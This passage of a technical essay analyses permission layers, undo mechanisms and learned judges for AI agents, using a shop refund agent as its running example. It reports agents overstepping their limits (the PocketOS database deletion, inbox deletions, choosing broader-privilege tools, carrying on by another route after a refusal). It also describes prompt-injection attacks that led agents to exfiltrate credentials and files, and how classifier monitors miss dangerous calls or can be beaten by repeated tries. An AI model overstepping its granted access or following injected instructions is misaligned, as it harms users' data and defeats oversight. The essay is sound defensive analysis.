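In those three tasks the real files were still intact and a user could have rejected the changes, but the experiment didn't measure whether users would. The projects had at most 41 lines of code. In a larger project, a person reviewing hundreds of changed files might well overlook a missing folder.

Staging also reduced interruptions, because the agent doesn't need approval for a change that somebody can still discard. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. It succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without.

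YoloFS suits a thin layer well because it records changes without having to judge them. But it covers only local files, and the PocketOS deletion happened on Railway's servers. YoloFS might have helped earlier, because by default it asks the user before an agent reads files outside the project. If the token was in such a file, Crane would have seen the request.

### Holding actions back

A service can protect its data by delaying deletions. Railway already gave people who clicked "delete" on its website 48 hours to change their minds, but the API that the agent called had no delay. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion and to the backups.

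A delay helps only if the agent can't shorten it. Zhong and colleagues make a similar point about Git, which many programmers rely on to undo changes. Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, and an agent with permission to write there can delete the history along with the files. Somebody also has to notice the harm before the delay ends. In 83% of the reports that mention when users noticed the harm, they noticed it immediately, so a two-day delay would often be enough.

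Another option is to hold the call until a person confirms it. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes a personal assistant that works this way. Its software treats every tool as able to change something unless the tool is marked read-only. When the model calls a tool without that mark, the software shows Lambert the call and waits up to ten minutes for his approval. If he approves, it runs exactly the call he saw.

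Lambert writes that this would have stopped both the PocketOS and the Yue incidents. He is probably right about Yue, because code outside the conversation can't lose the rule when the software compacts the conversation. It is less clear that this would have stopped the PocketOS incident, because the agent sent its request with a shell command. The software would have had to hold every shell command, and the developer would have had to read them all. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, users had set their agents to run without asking.

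*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back the effects of a whole task instead of single calls. While the agent works, the runtime makes local changes in a shadow copy and puts outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. At the end it checks everything together, including which data went into which message, and then either releases it all or discards it all. If Rosa's agent handled the kettle complaint this way, the refund and the apology would wait in the outbox until the agent had finished. So would an email to the stranger, which the runtime could discard before it was sent.

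Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the agent caused a forbidden effect in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 of them in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. A typical rollback took about 4 milliseconds. The researchers built their own versions of the existing defences, so the gap may be smaller with other implementations.

An outbox can't hold back a request whose answer the agent needs. If the agent has to ask the warehouse whether a replacement kettle is in stock, the question must go out before the agent can decide what to tell the customer.

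### Undoing what has already happened

Once an effect has left the outbox, a runtime can at best cancel it with a second action. *Planarian* (2026) describes a runtime that records a compensating action for each change to a remote service, such as deleting an event that the agent added. When the user asks for a rollback, the runtime carries out these actions and restores local files from a snapshot. The remote service doesn't need its own undo function, and the mechanism adds about 3% overhead.

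Compensating actions, which undo earlier ones, need permissions too. An agent that may create events but not delete them can't remove one it created by mistake, so the runtime has to delete it with a permission the agent lacks. Someone also has to determine the compensating action. According to *POLAR* (2026), an earlier system called SagaLLM relies on logic generated by a language model, which makes its ability to undo actions only as dependable as the model.

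*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a complete rollback must also clear the abandoned steps from the agent's history and stored notes. Otherwise, Rosa could restore the returns policy but leave the hidden text that caused the damage in the agent's notes, where it could affect the next run.

How much Rosa can repair depends on the effect:

| Effect | Before it happens | Afterwards |
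|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the returns policy | Write to a copy | Restore the old version |
| Deleting a file on a remote service | Delay the deletion | Restore it until the delay runs out |
| Refunding an order | Hold the refund | Ask the customer to pay again |
| Sending an email | Hold the email | Send a correction |
| Reading a secret | Ask Rosa first | Change the secret, if it is a password |

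Undo is weakest in the lower rows. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation would cost too much, so a refund to a thief's card is probably irreversible. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that few systems can roll back anything, and fewer still can reverse a payment or deletion outside the agent's own records. Zhong and colleagues don't try to undo the reading of secrets, and YoloFS can only block the read or ask the user first.

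Lost time is also hard to make up for. PocketOS eventually recovered its data, but the deletion happened on a Friday, and on Saturday people arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers piece reservations together from payment histories, calendars and emails.

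## Who writes the permissions

Railway's API deleted the PocketOS database because the token permitted it. A permission-checking layer configured with the same permissions would also have allowed the call. Sharma and Grossman accept this limit for AC4A, which can't enforce a restriction that the person writing the permissions forgot to include.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder set out the standard remedy in 1975. Under their principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions that the job requires. If a job takes the calls c₁, …, cₙ, it requires

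N = need(c₁) ∪ … ∪ need(cₙ).

The principle is that grants should cover N and nothing more. If G leaves out part of N, the job fails. Anything in G beyond N doesn't help with the job, but a hijacked or mistaken agent can still use it.

For a fixed program, a developer can often work out N in advance from the code. An agent chooses its calls as it goes along, so N may be unknown until it has done some of the work. Two requests from Rosa show the difference:

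- "Refund order 4417 and tell the customer." The agent needs to read that order, refund it once for up to $40, and send one email to the address on the order. Rosa can grant exactly this before the agent starts.
- "Find out why this customer's replacement kettle never arrived, and put it right." The warehouse may have forgotten it, the courier may have lost it, or the address may be wrong. The agent might need to email the warehouse, file a claim, correct the address or issue a refund, and Rosa can't know which until someone has read the correspondence.

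For the second request, Rosa could grant every permission that any of these outcomes might require. Most would go unused, and a hijacked agent would have them all. Or she could start with permission to read and add more as the agent finds out what went wrong, but then the reason for each addition would come from material that a stranger may have written. Shi and colleagues call this a fundamental challenge, because legitimate and malicious reasons for more permissions reach the agent through the same channel.

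### Agents that choose the broader tool

Unneeded permissions would matter less if agents didn't use them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three were narrow tools that needed few permissions, and three were broad tools that needed more, such as administrator access or the power to skip an approval step. The narrow tools sometimes failed because of temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors. The researchers counted the tasks in which a model used a broad tool within five turns, before it had tried all the narrow ones.

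Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to a broad tool in 13 tasks after one narrow tool failed, and in 35 after two failed. A person might also try something else after two failures, but the habit can cause harm. The PocketOS agent was dealing with a login problem when it picked up a token meant for another purpose.

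Instructing models to prefer narrow tools reduced their use of broad ones, though less once the tools began to fail. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably carry over to tool choice. One method cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at tool choice cut Qwen3-8B's use of broad tools from 64.9% to 27.0%.

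Removing the broad tools would bring the rate to zero for every model. In this benchmark, it would also have almost no downside, because the researchers had made sure the narrow tools were sufficient. In a real company, someone has to work out which tools are sufficient for each task.

### Fixed rules from a developer

A developer, the user, an ordinary program or a language model could write the permissions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems for tailoring permissions to individual users and compares them with five commercial agents. It finds sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between the academic proposals and the commercial agents.

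In the simplest arrangement, a developer writes a single set of rules to cover every task, as with the four permissions of Rosa's agent. An expert can review the rules once, and nobody has to make security decisions during a task. But the rules must allow everything any task might need, so an agent refunding one kettle also has permission to refund every other order in the north.

Anthropic chose fixed limits for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, because it couldn't expect a typical user to judge a shell command. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the agent's code runs in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user selects and approved network addresses. One approved address was Anthropic's own API, which the product requires.

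An outside report showed how an attacker could exploit this. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to that account. The network filter let the upload through because the destination was on the list.

A fixed rule can be much broader than its author realises, even when the author also runs the service it covers. Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a set of safe destinations, but the list permitted every function available at those destinations, including uploads to other people's accounts. The company now blocks requests to its API that don't carry the virtual machine's own session token.

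### Approval by the user

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before letting it change a file, run a command or use the network. In principle, this gives least privilege, because the user grants each call only when the agent needs it. But users approved roughly 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later figure of 97%.

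Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A better test is whether people notice a dangerous one. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

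Anthropic published the study to support its decision to replace most of these requests with a model that judges tool calls. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. But the stakes were low throughout each session, so they don't explain the drop from 17% to 5%. Approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention the more requests they see, explains it better.

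Users also grant broad permissions to make the requests stop. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. By Anthropic's count, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off.

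Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, then watched the agent carry on by another route and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. A layer with fixed grants would at least have blocked the other route if that route needed the same permission.

One way to reduce fatigue is to ask less often. Anthropic added a sandbox in which Claude Code may read files and write inside its workspace, but has no network access by default. It works mostly without asking inside the sandbox, and approval requests fell by 84%. This moves much of the decision back to whoever configures the sandbox. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out, each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation.

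Another way is to ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each call. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, but that still means they have read it. Rosa would probably do better to approve "email the warehouse, then refund if the kettle is out of stock" than to click through seven calls.

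A model could also learn to answer permission requests for the user. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), a model predicted users' choices with 94.4% accuracy when it was highly confident, and 66.9% when it had no history of the user's earlier decisions. The same study found that people give agents more permissions than the agents need, so even a perfect predictor would repeat that mistake.

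### Grants derived by a program

Ordinary software can write the permissions for tasks that follow a fixed pattern. If Rosa starts a refund by clicking a button beside order 4417, the shop's software already has the price and the customer's address. It can issue only the permissions needed to refund that amount and email that customer, each for a single use.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, extend this idea to tasks with several steps. A developer first describes each tool by the facts it requires, the facts it produces and its level of risk. A risky tool also has a fact that must authorise it, such as "recipient confirmed". A program then decides which tools the agent can see:

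1. It searches for the cheapest chain of tools that leads from the known facts to the goal, with an extra cost for risky tools.
2. It shows the agent only the next tool in the chain.
3. If that tool is risky and its authorising fact is missing, the program hides it and shows a tool that can establish the fact, such as one that asks the user to confirm.

The researchers tested this on 182 synthetic tasks with a registry of about 100 tools. Instead of a language model they used a simple scripted agent that obeyed a planted instruction whenever it could see the tool the attacker wanted:

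| Tools the agent could see | Risky tools visible per step | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26.00 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best matched the request | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Those whose required facts were present | 1.51 | 100% | 75% |
| Next in the chain, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 100% | 25% |
| Next in the chain, low extra cost for risk | 0.15 | 89% | 0% |
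| Next in the chain, higher extra cost for risk | 0.18 | 100% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because an agent can't call a tool that the software has removed. Risky calls also fell from 25% to 0% with seven real models. The completion rates are more informative. When the penalty for risk was low, the program planned routes through a dangerous shortcut and then withheld the tool, so the task failed. When the penalty was higher, it chose the longer, authorised route. The 25% result for attacks also shows that a short list of tools isn't enough if the wrong tool is on it.

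The method depends on trustworthy authorising facts. If a customer's email can set "recipient confirmed", the protection fails, as Iyer and Babu report. In the benchmark, reading an email is enough to establish approval to delete it, which would be much too weak a check for Rosa's inbox. The method also doesn't check a tool's arguments once the agent can see the tool. Finally, it needs a goal that someone can state as a fact, such as "The refund for order 4417 has gone out", rather than "put it right".

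Descriptions of tools can be wrong as well. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that is described as writing text to a file, but whose code also sends the length of the text to a service that collects usage statistics. A program that derived grants from the description would miss the second effect.

Adam and colleagues therefore analyse the code to find every effect a tool could have. The analysis alone would be too strict because it can't determine which file a tool will write to before the agent supplies the name, so they also have developers put small sandboxes inside each tool to check the actual file or address during the call. The agent's software then needs proof that the server is running the analysed code. This is more dependable than reading a description, but it requires the tools' developers to cooperate.

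### Policies written by a model

An open request such as "put it right" doesn't fit a button or a list of facts, so several recent systems have a language model write the rules. Every call that runs is still guaranteed to belong to A(P), the set of calls that the policy P allows, no matter who wrote P. But nothing ensures that A(P) is what Rosa wanted. And if the model reads a stranger's text and its changes to the rules take effect without approval, the proof's third premise fails, because someone untrusted can influence the grants.

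AgentDojo (2024) included a simple defence in which a model writes the permissions. Before the agent starts, the model lists the tools the task requires, and the software removes the others. This tool filter can't restrict how the agent uses the remaining tools, so it doesn't help when the task and the attack need the same ones. An agent that needs to email a customer, for example, can also email an attacker. The agent also can't use a removed tool if it turns out to need it partway through the task. When Shi and colleagues reran the filter, agents using it completed fewer tasks and resisted fewer attacks than agents using Progent, whose rules can also restrict a tool's arguments.

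Progent's model writes its first policy from the user's request, before it has read any outside data. The policy can then change as the agent works:

1. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need an update. It makes this decision without seeing what the tool returned.
2. If an update might be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy, P′.
3. A solver, which is ordinary software that proves logical statements, checks whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P).
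4. If so, the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked, and it takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval.

Without the user's approval, the set of permitted calls can shrink but not grow. When Rosa asks about the missing kettle, the first policy might let the agent read only her mail and the order. If the agent learns that the warehouse never sent the kettle, the model can propose adding permission to email the warehouse, and Rosa decides whether to allow it. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates needed the user's approval.

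An attacker who fools the model can't add a permission unless the approver agrees, but he can still influence which permissions remain. Suppose the policy permits refunds on any northern order, and the attacker uses hidden text to make the model narrow this to his own order. The solver accepts the change because that order was already permitted. The agent gains no new permissions, but it can no longer refund any other order.

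Shi and colleagues tested several ways of handling updates on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o both as the agent and as the author of the policies:

| Handling of updates | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No policy at all | 39.9% |
| First policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| All updates accepted automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Accepting every update did better than accepting none, because most updates narrow the policy. The agent also completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

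The researchers got 0% by assuming that the reviewer would reject any malicious address. Anthropic's testers were far less reliable, even early in a session. Asking less often would help Rosa, but probably not enough to reach zero. The other figures don't depend on a careful reviewer. Attacks aimed at the model that writes the policies raised the success rate only slightly.

### Translating rules that people have already written

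A model's task is easier if a person has already decided on the rules. Brooker says that most people don't want to learn Cedar, so AWS lets them write rules in plain English. A model translates the rules into Cedar, and AWS's software checks the result against the tool definitions and flags rules that are too broad or too narrow. If the shop translates its rules before the agent starts work, a stranger's email can't influence the translation.

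The translation can still be wrong. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system in which a person first approves a plan of what the policy should do. The model then proposes rules, and a verifier checks each proposal against the plan. The resulting policy matched a correct policy prepared independently in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. In every completed run that went wrong, the mistake was in the plan. Reviewing the plan is therefore a better use of a person's time than reviewing the finished code.

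*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar loop, but with no approved plan to compare against. Ordinary software checks the grammar of the Cedar rules and looks for contradictions. A second language model does the most important check, whether the rules have the right meaning, but it is less dependable than the software.

### A ceiling on what the model can grant

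Deriving permissions from a request also assumes the request is honest. In February 2026, during a security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee instructions to paste into Claude Code. Most of them looked like routine setup, but one step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A model that wrote a policy from these instructions might well have permitted both the read and the upload, because the user appeared to have asked for them. A fixed block on unknown network addresses would have stopped the upload.

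A model's policy should therefore operate inside limits that a person has set. Progent lets a company set these limits as fixed rules. Under its algorithm, any call the fixed rules explicitly forbid stays forbidden, but a call they don't mention goes to the model's policy, which may allow it. This guarantee is weaker than the one Shi and colleagues state, which is that the rules and the policy together never allow more than the rules do alone. In the AgentDojo tests, the fixed rules allowed some harmless reading tools and forbade nothing, so the model's policies decided every other call.

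Agent libOS is safer here because the agent's capability and the task's ceiling must both permit an operation. Rosa's shop could do the same by keeping the four permissions fixed and letting a model write a narrower policy for each request. If the policy is too narrow, the agent fails and Rosa does the job herself. Even if a stranger tricks the model into writing the widest possible policy, the agent has only the four permissions.

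## Whether a learned judge must be added

Even under a fixed ceiling, Rosa's agent can refund a customer who is lying. A common proposal is to add a learned judge, a second model that reads each tool call with some of its context and decides whether the call should run. The argument for adding one goes like this:

1. Some harmful calls differ from useful ones only in purpose or context.
2. A check of ownership and permissions takes no account of either.
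3. So the check must either allow those harms or forbid the useful calls as well.

Suppose the agent refunds $40 for order 4417, whose kettle arrived cracked. It then refunds $40 for order 4431, whose buyer received a good kettle but sent a forged photo of a broken one. Both orders are northern, and both refunds match the purchase price and go to the card used for the purchase. The second buyer deceived the agent without hijacking it.

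### What the argument proves

These two refunds differ only in context, but many attacks differ from legitimate calls in other ways. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a landlord's notice and raises the rent payment, which is number 7 on the user's list of scheduled payments. An attacker has hidden text in the notice telling the agent to redirect payment 6, a Spotify subscription, to the attacker's account. Both calls use the same tool, so a list of allowed tools can't separate them, but a rule that allows changes only to payment 7 can do so without a learned judge.

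No such rule can separate the refunds, because a non-learned check computes its answer only from the call and the shop's records. The kettle in order 4417 may have arrived cracked, or the buyer may have forged the complaint. The call and the records are the same in either case, so the check must give the same answer, however many rules it contains.

The same reasoning applies to the judge, though. It also reads the complaint and the photo, and a good enough forgery makes these look the same whether the claim is honest or fraudulent. A judge can help only when the evidence differs, for example because the buyer copied his photo from a website. If the giveaway is that he has claimed for three broken kettles this year, an ordinary rule that counts claims is enough.

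The conclusion also leaves out some options. The shop could pay only after the warehouse has scanned in the returned kettle, which would give the layer a record of the kettle's condition to check, but honest customers would then have to post a broken kettle and wait. The layer could hold the refund until Rosa approves it, or the shop could accept that a lie sometimes costs it $40. So the argument shows that a permission check leaves a gap, but not that a learned judge has to fill it.

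### Fixed limits, learned defences or both

Brooker wants the limits on an agent to be deterministic and outside the agent. He accepts that steering and careful prompting help an agent succeed more often and at lower cost, but calls them "insufficient for safety". Companies use agents because agents find solutions nobody planned for. A control inside the agent has to restrict that flexibility without destroying it, and he thinks it is hard to get strong guarantees that way. If a fixed limit sits outside the agent, a shop can work out its largest possible loss on refunds without keeping up with the latest injection techniques.

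His objection is to controls inside the agent, so it doesn't rule out a separate judge. It does mean an organization shouldn't count the judge as part of the limit, because a learned model is neither deterministic nor exact.

*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026), a demonstration by two Google employees, describes a support agent whose customer says a $149 order arrived damaged and demands $10,000. The gateway applies a fixed limit that blocks a refund of $10,000 and allows one of $149, but it does not check whether the order was damaged. Fixed rules can also contain mistakes. The sample code only looks for the characters "149.00" in the database command, so it would allow a refund of $1,149.00.

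Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, argue for combining fixed limits with learned defences. Their example is an agent sending an email after reading a document, which may be because the user asked for a summary or because an attacker is stealing the contents. A simple fixed rule handles this badly because its author can't anticipate every context. Learned defences can take context into account and make attacks harder. They include training the agent on examples of attacks, having a smaller model screen its inputs and outputs, and having a model predict whether a plan will end badly. But Díaz and colleagues say none of these gives an absolute guarantee, so critical or irreversible actions also need fixed limits.

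A layer that tracks data labels can often distinguish a permitted recipient from a thief without a learned model, so the email example supports Google's position less than it seems to. The refund example supports it better, because no label records whether a customer is honest.

### How often a judge is wrong

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code is a learned judge that many people already use. Before a potentially risky call runs, a classifier (a model that sorts calls into safe and dangerous) reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If that stage flags the call, a second stage reasons about the same material at greater length.

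The second stage reduced wrong refusals from 8.5% to 0.4% in Anthropic's tests of March 2026. It also raised the share of dangerous calls that got through, from 6.6% to 17% in a set of real cases. Later tests gave very different results:

| Test | Dangerous calls allowed | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees | | 0.4% |
| 52 real calls that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% | |
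| 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | 5.7% | |
| 1,053 planted dangerous commands, August 2026 | 11% | |
| Attacks written by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | |
| Ambiguous tasks, counting only calls the classifier judged | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Ambiguous tasks, counting all calls that changed something | 81.0% | |

The 17% comes from only 52 calls, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted the user's request as consent. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

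The last two rows come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), who wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. They attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different workload, which seems reasonable because they chose cases that are hard to judge.

The study also found that 36.8% of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check in auto mode. When the usual command for a clean-up wasn't available, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file. A learned judge therefore needs complete mediation, as a permission check does, meaning that every action must go through it.

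Resistance to injection looks much better. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe the problem is solved but wants more independent confirmation. The result also shows little about how much the judge contributes, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without the judge.

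The main objection to learned judges is that they make mistakes and attackers can fool them. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) reports that research in 2025 showed that attackers who adapt to a model's defences can systematically defeat them. Even without adapting, an attacker gains from trying again. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting past the judge, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 52%. Real attempts aren't independent, and auto mode stops asking the classifier after three refusals in a row, but a stranger can always send another email. Trying again doesn't help an attacker get a southern refund, because the permission check refuses it every time.

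A low error rate on dangerous calls can also hide a high rate of needless refusals. Sharma and colleagues therefore measure both. For each task, they offer a defence calls that the task needs and calls that it doesn't, including calls the agent never tried to make. They then compute the share of needed calls that the defence allows and its leakage:

leakage = total weight of unneeded calls allowed ÷ total weight of unneeded calls offered.

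The weights reflect possible harm, so an irreversible payment counts 27 times as much as an unneeded read. Among five defences, including AC4A and auto mode, two had leakage within 0.009 of each other, but the one that leaked less completed 37 percentage points more of the tasks. A tighter defence therefore isn't necessarily less useful. The researchers also found that leakage changed when they ran the same questions through a defence again.

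### What the judge should read

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because hidden instructions usually arrive in them. This works well for code. If the agent tries to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can block the attempt without reading the file that contained the instruction.

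A judge built like Anthropic's would not see the evidence for Rosa's refunds, because the complaint and the photo reach the agent as results of reading her mail. The judge would receive only two nearly identical refund calls and Rosa's instruction to deal with complaints. A judge that does read the complaint can look for signs of forgery, but then the stranger can use the complaint to write to the judge as well as to the agent.

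As a compromise, a separate model could examine the photo and give the judge only a score. Text hidden in the photo could still corrupt the score, but it couldn't give the judge new instructions.

### Permissions that include an intent

Some designers put the purpose into the permission itself. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgenticOS* that users authorise tasks, while operating systems grant general access to files and networks. In their proposed system, an agent must submit a Manifest before it starts, which is a structured declaration of the task's inputs, outputs, network addresses, tools and points where a person must confirm. The system then builds an environment with no interface for anything the Manifest leaves out.

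The agent submits the Manifest, but the security analysis assumes that Manifests come from a trusted source. That assumption holds only if someone trustworthy reviews what the agent declares, because a hijacked agent could declare anything. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may declare "data analysis" and then scan a network, and that no program can determine the true purpose of arbitrary code. Their system therefore restricts the agent to the declared interfaces, monitors what it does and prompts a person to confirm risky effects, but never checks purpose directly.

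Guerin and Guerin define intent much more simply. In KAIJU, it is a whole number that the caller sets: 0 for observing, 1 for operating and 2 for an explicit override. Each tool has an impact on the same scale, such as 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. A call to tool t with arguments p by user u runs only if

t ∈ S, I(t, p) ≤ min(σ, cₛ) and C(t, p, u) = allow.

S is the set of permitted tools, I is the impact, σ is the intent level and cₛ is the cap on a given tool. C is the answer from an outside service that decides who may use which resource. The model can't set σ because, as Guerin and Guerin note, this would amount to asking it to approve its own actions.

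This rule would have protected Summer Yue's inbox. She had asked only for suggestions, so the right level was 0, and the gate would have refused every deletion even after the agent lost her instruction. But the rule can't separate the two refunds, because if refunds have impact 1, level 1 allows both and level 0 refuses both.

A Manifest has the same problem, because "refund customers whose kettles arrived broken" describes what the agent is trying to do in both cases. Rosa can establish her own intent, and the caller can establish the agent's task, but neither can establish whether the buyer is honest. Declared intent therefore helps against hijacking and overreach, which take the agent outside its task, but much less against deception within the task.

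### A judge that can only refuse

A learned judge can make mistakes without weakening the guarantee if it can only refuse calls that the layer would otherwise allow. Let J(c, h) be its decision on call c after history h. The layer runs c only if the grants in G cover need(c) and J(c, h) = allow. Every call in the trace therefore belongs to P, the permitted set.

The earlier induction still holds, because it relies only on the fact that no call runs unless G covers what it needs. The judge adds a second condition, so it can block a call but can't allow one that needs more than G covers.

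The proof holds for any judge J, even one that is wrong, inconsistent or under the stranger's control. The worst the judge can do to the guarantee is allow everything, which leaves the shop with the layer alone. The agent still can't refund a southern order, and it can refund at most $80,000 in the north.

This works only if the judge can do nothing except answer. If it could call tools or edit grants, it would be another agent that the layer had to control.

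The proof is also limited to calls and doesn't cover information flow. A judge that had read the solicitor's message might refuse certain refunds only if the sale was going ahead, and a customer could notice the pattern. Clarkson and Schneider's example of the secret bit showed that removing some of a system's possible runs can create a leak. A shop that relies on data labels would have to label the judge's answers too.

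People could also weaken the protection by expanding G, which the proof takes as given. If a shop let the agent refund southern orders because the judge seemed reliable, the guaranteed limit on losses would rise, however well the judge performed.

### What wrong refusals cost

Anthropic says a coding agent that is wrongly refused usually has to retry only once, because it receives the reason and finds another way. KAIJU returns only a generic error, to avoid revealing its limits to the model. This makes it harder for a hijacked agent to probe those limits, but also makes it harder for an agent that hasn't been hijacked to recover from a wrong refusal.

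A refund has no obvious alternative route. If the judge refuses a valid claim, the customer waits until Rosa handles it. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false. Error rates from coding won't carry over exactly to refunds, but they show how much the result could vary:

| Error rates taken from | False claims refused, out of 20 | Honest claims refused, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
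| Anthropic's tests of March 2026 | 17 | 4 |
| Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks | 6 | 313 |

If each false claim costs $40 and Rosa spends three minutes on each refusal, the judge saves $680 and takes about an hour of her time at the better rates. At the worse rates, it saves $240, takes 16 hours of her time, and makes 313 honest customers wait. Refunds based on a stranger's story are probably more like the ambiguous tasks than routine coding, so the shop should test the judge on its own past claims before relying on it.

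A stranger could also cause refusals deliberately, for instance with hidden text that makes ordinary complaints look like attacks. When auto mode runs without a user present, it ends the session after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, so a few messages could hold up Rosa's whole inbox. This harm is usually easier to repair than a payment to a thief, but the guarantee on calls doesn't prevent it.

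### A judge that can grant

But if the judge can also approve calls that the agent has no permission to make, the agent can make any call in P ∪ A, where A is the set of calls that someone could persuade the judge to approve. Nobody knows how large A is. One mistaken approval is enough to allow a southern refund. Language models that write permissions raise the same problem unless a fixed ceiling limits the permissions they can grant.

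Auto mode adds restrictions for users who had let every call run without approval, since its classifier can only refuse calls that would otherwise have run. It loosens control for users who had checked each request carefully, because calls that would have waited for them now run on the classifier's approval. Anthropic describes it as a substantial improvement for the first group and "arguably a regression" for the second. Few users seem to check that carefully, since the paid testers rarely noticed a dangerous command.

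A company can still put fixed limits around the classifier. Claude Code applies the user's permission rules first, so a rule that blocks a command still blocks it in auto mode. Auto mode ignores rules that allow any Python script or shell command, since those would let the agent bypass the classifier.

### Deterministic checks first

*AgentKernel* describes a system that uses a learned judge only for some tool calls. When an agent requests a call, ordinary software first checks it against the agent's permissions, the tool's declared needs and a list of forbidden actions. If these checks mark the call as ambiguous or high-impact, a language model assesses whether the call fits the user's goal and may request a person's confirmation. Before the tool runs, the operating system's kernel receives a list of the files and addresses the tool may use, and applies it to every process the tool starts.

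The permissions combine by intersection:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx.

The developer sets the maximum, the operator grants part of it, and the kernel narrows it further according to context. Each stage can remove permissions but not add them. The language model's approval lets an escalated call run, but only within limits that the model can't widen. This is close to the refuse-only arrangement. The paper presents an architecture and leaves machine-checked proofs for later work.

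Running the fixed rules first saves time, since they take less than a millisecond and most calls never reach the model. But the model then judges only the calls that the rules escalate. Rosa's two refunds are small, northern and correctly priced, so the rules might well allow both, and the model would never examine the forged photo. The paper excludes poor decisions that comply with policy from its scope because it treats them as problems of reliability rather than security.

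Somebody at the shop therefore has to write the rule for which refunds need judgement. It could let a first $40 claim through, send a customer's second claim in a year to the judge, and hold refunds on $400 orders for Rosa. Even with auto mode as the default, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
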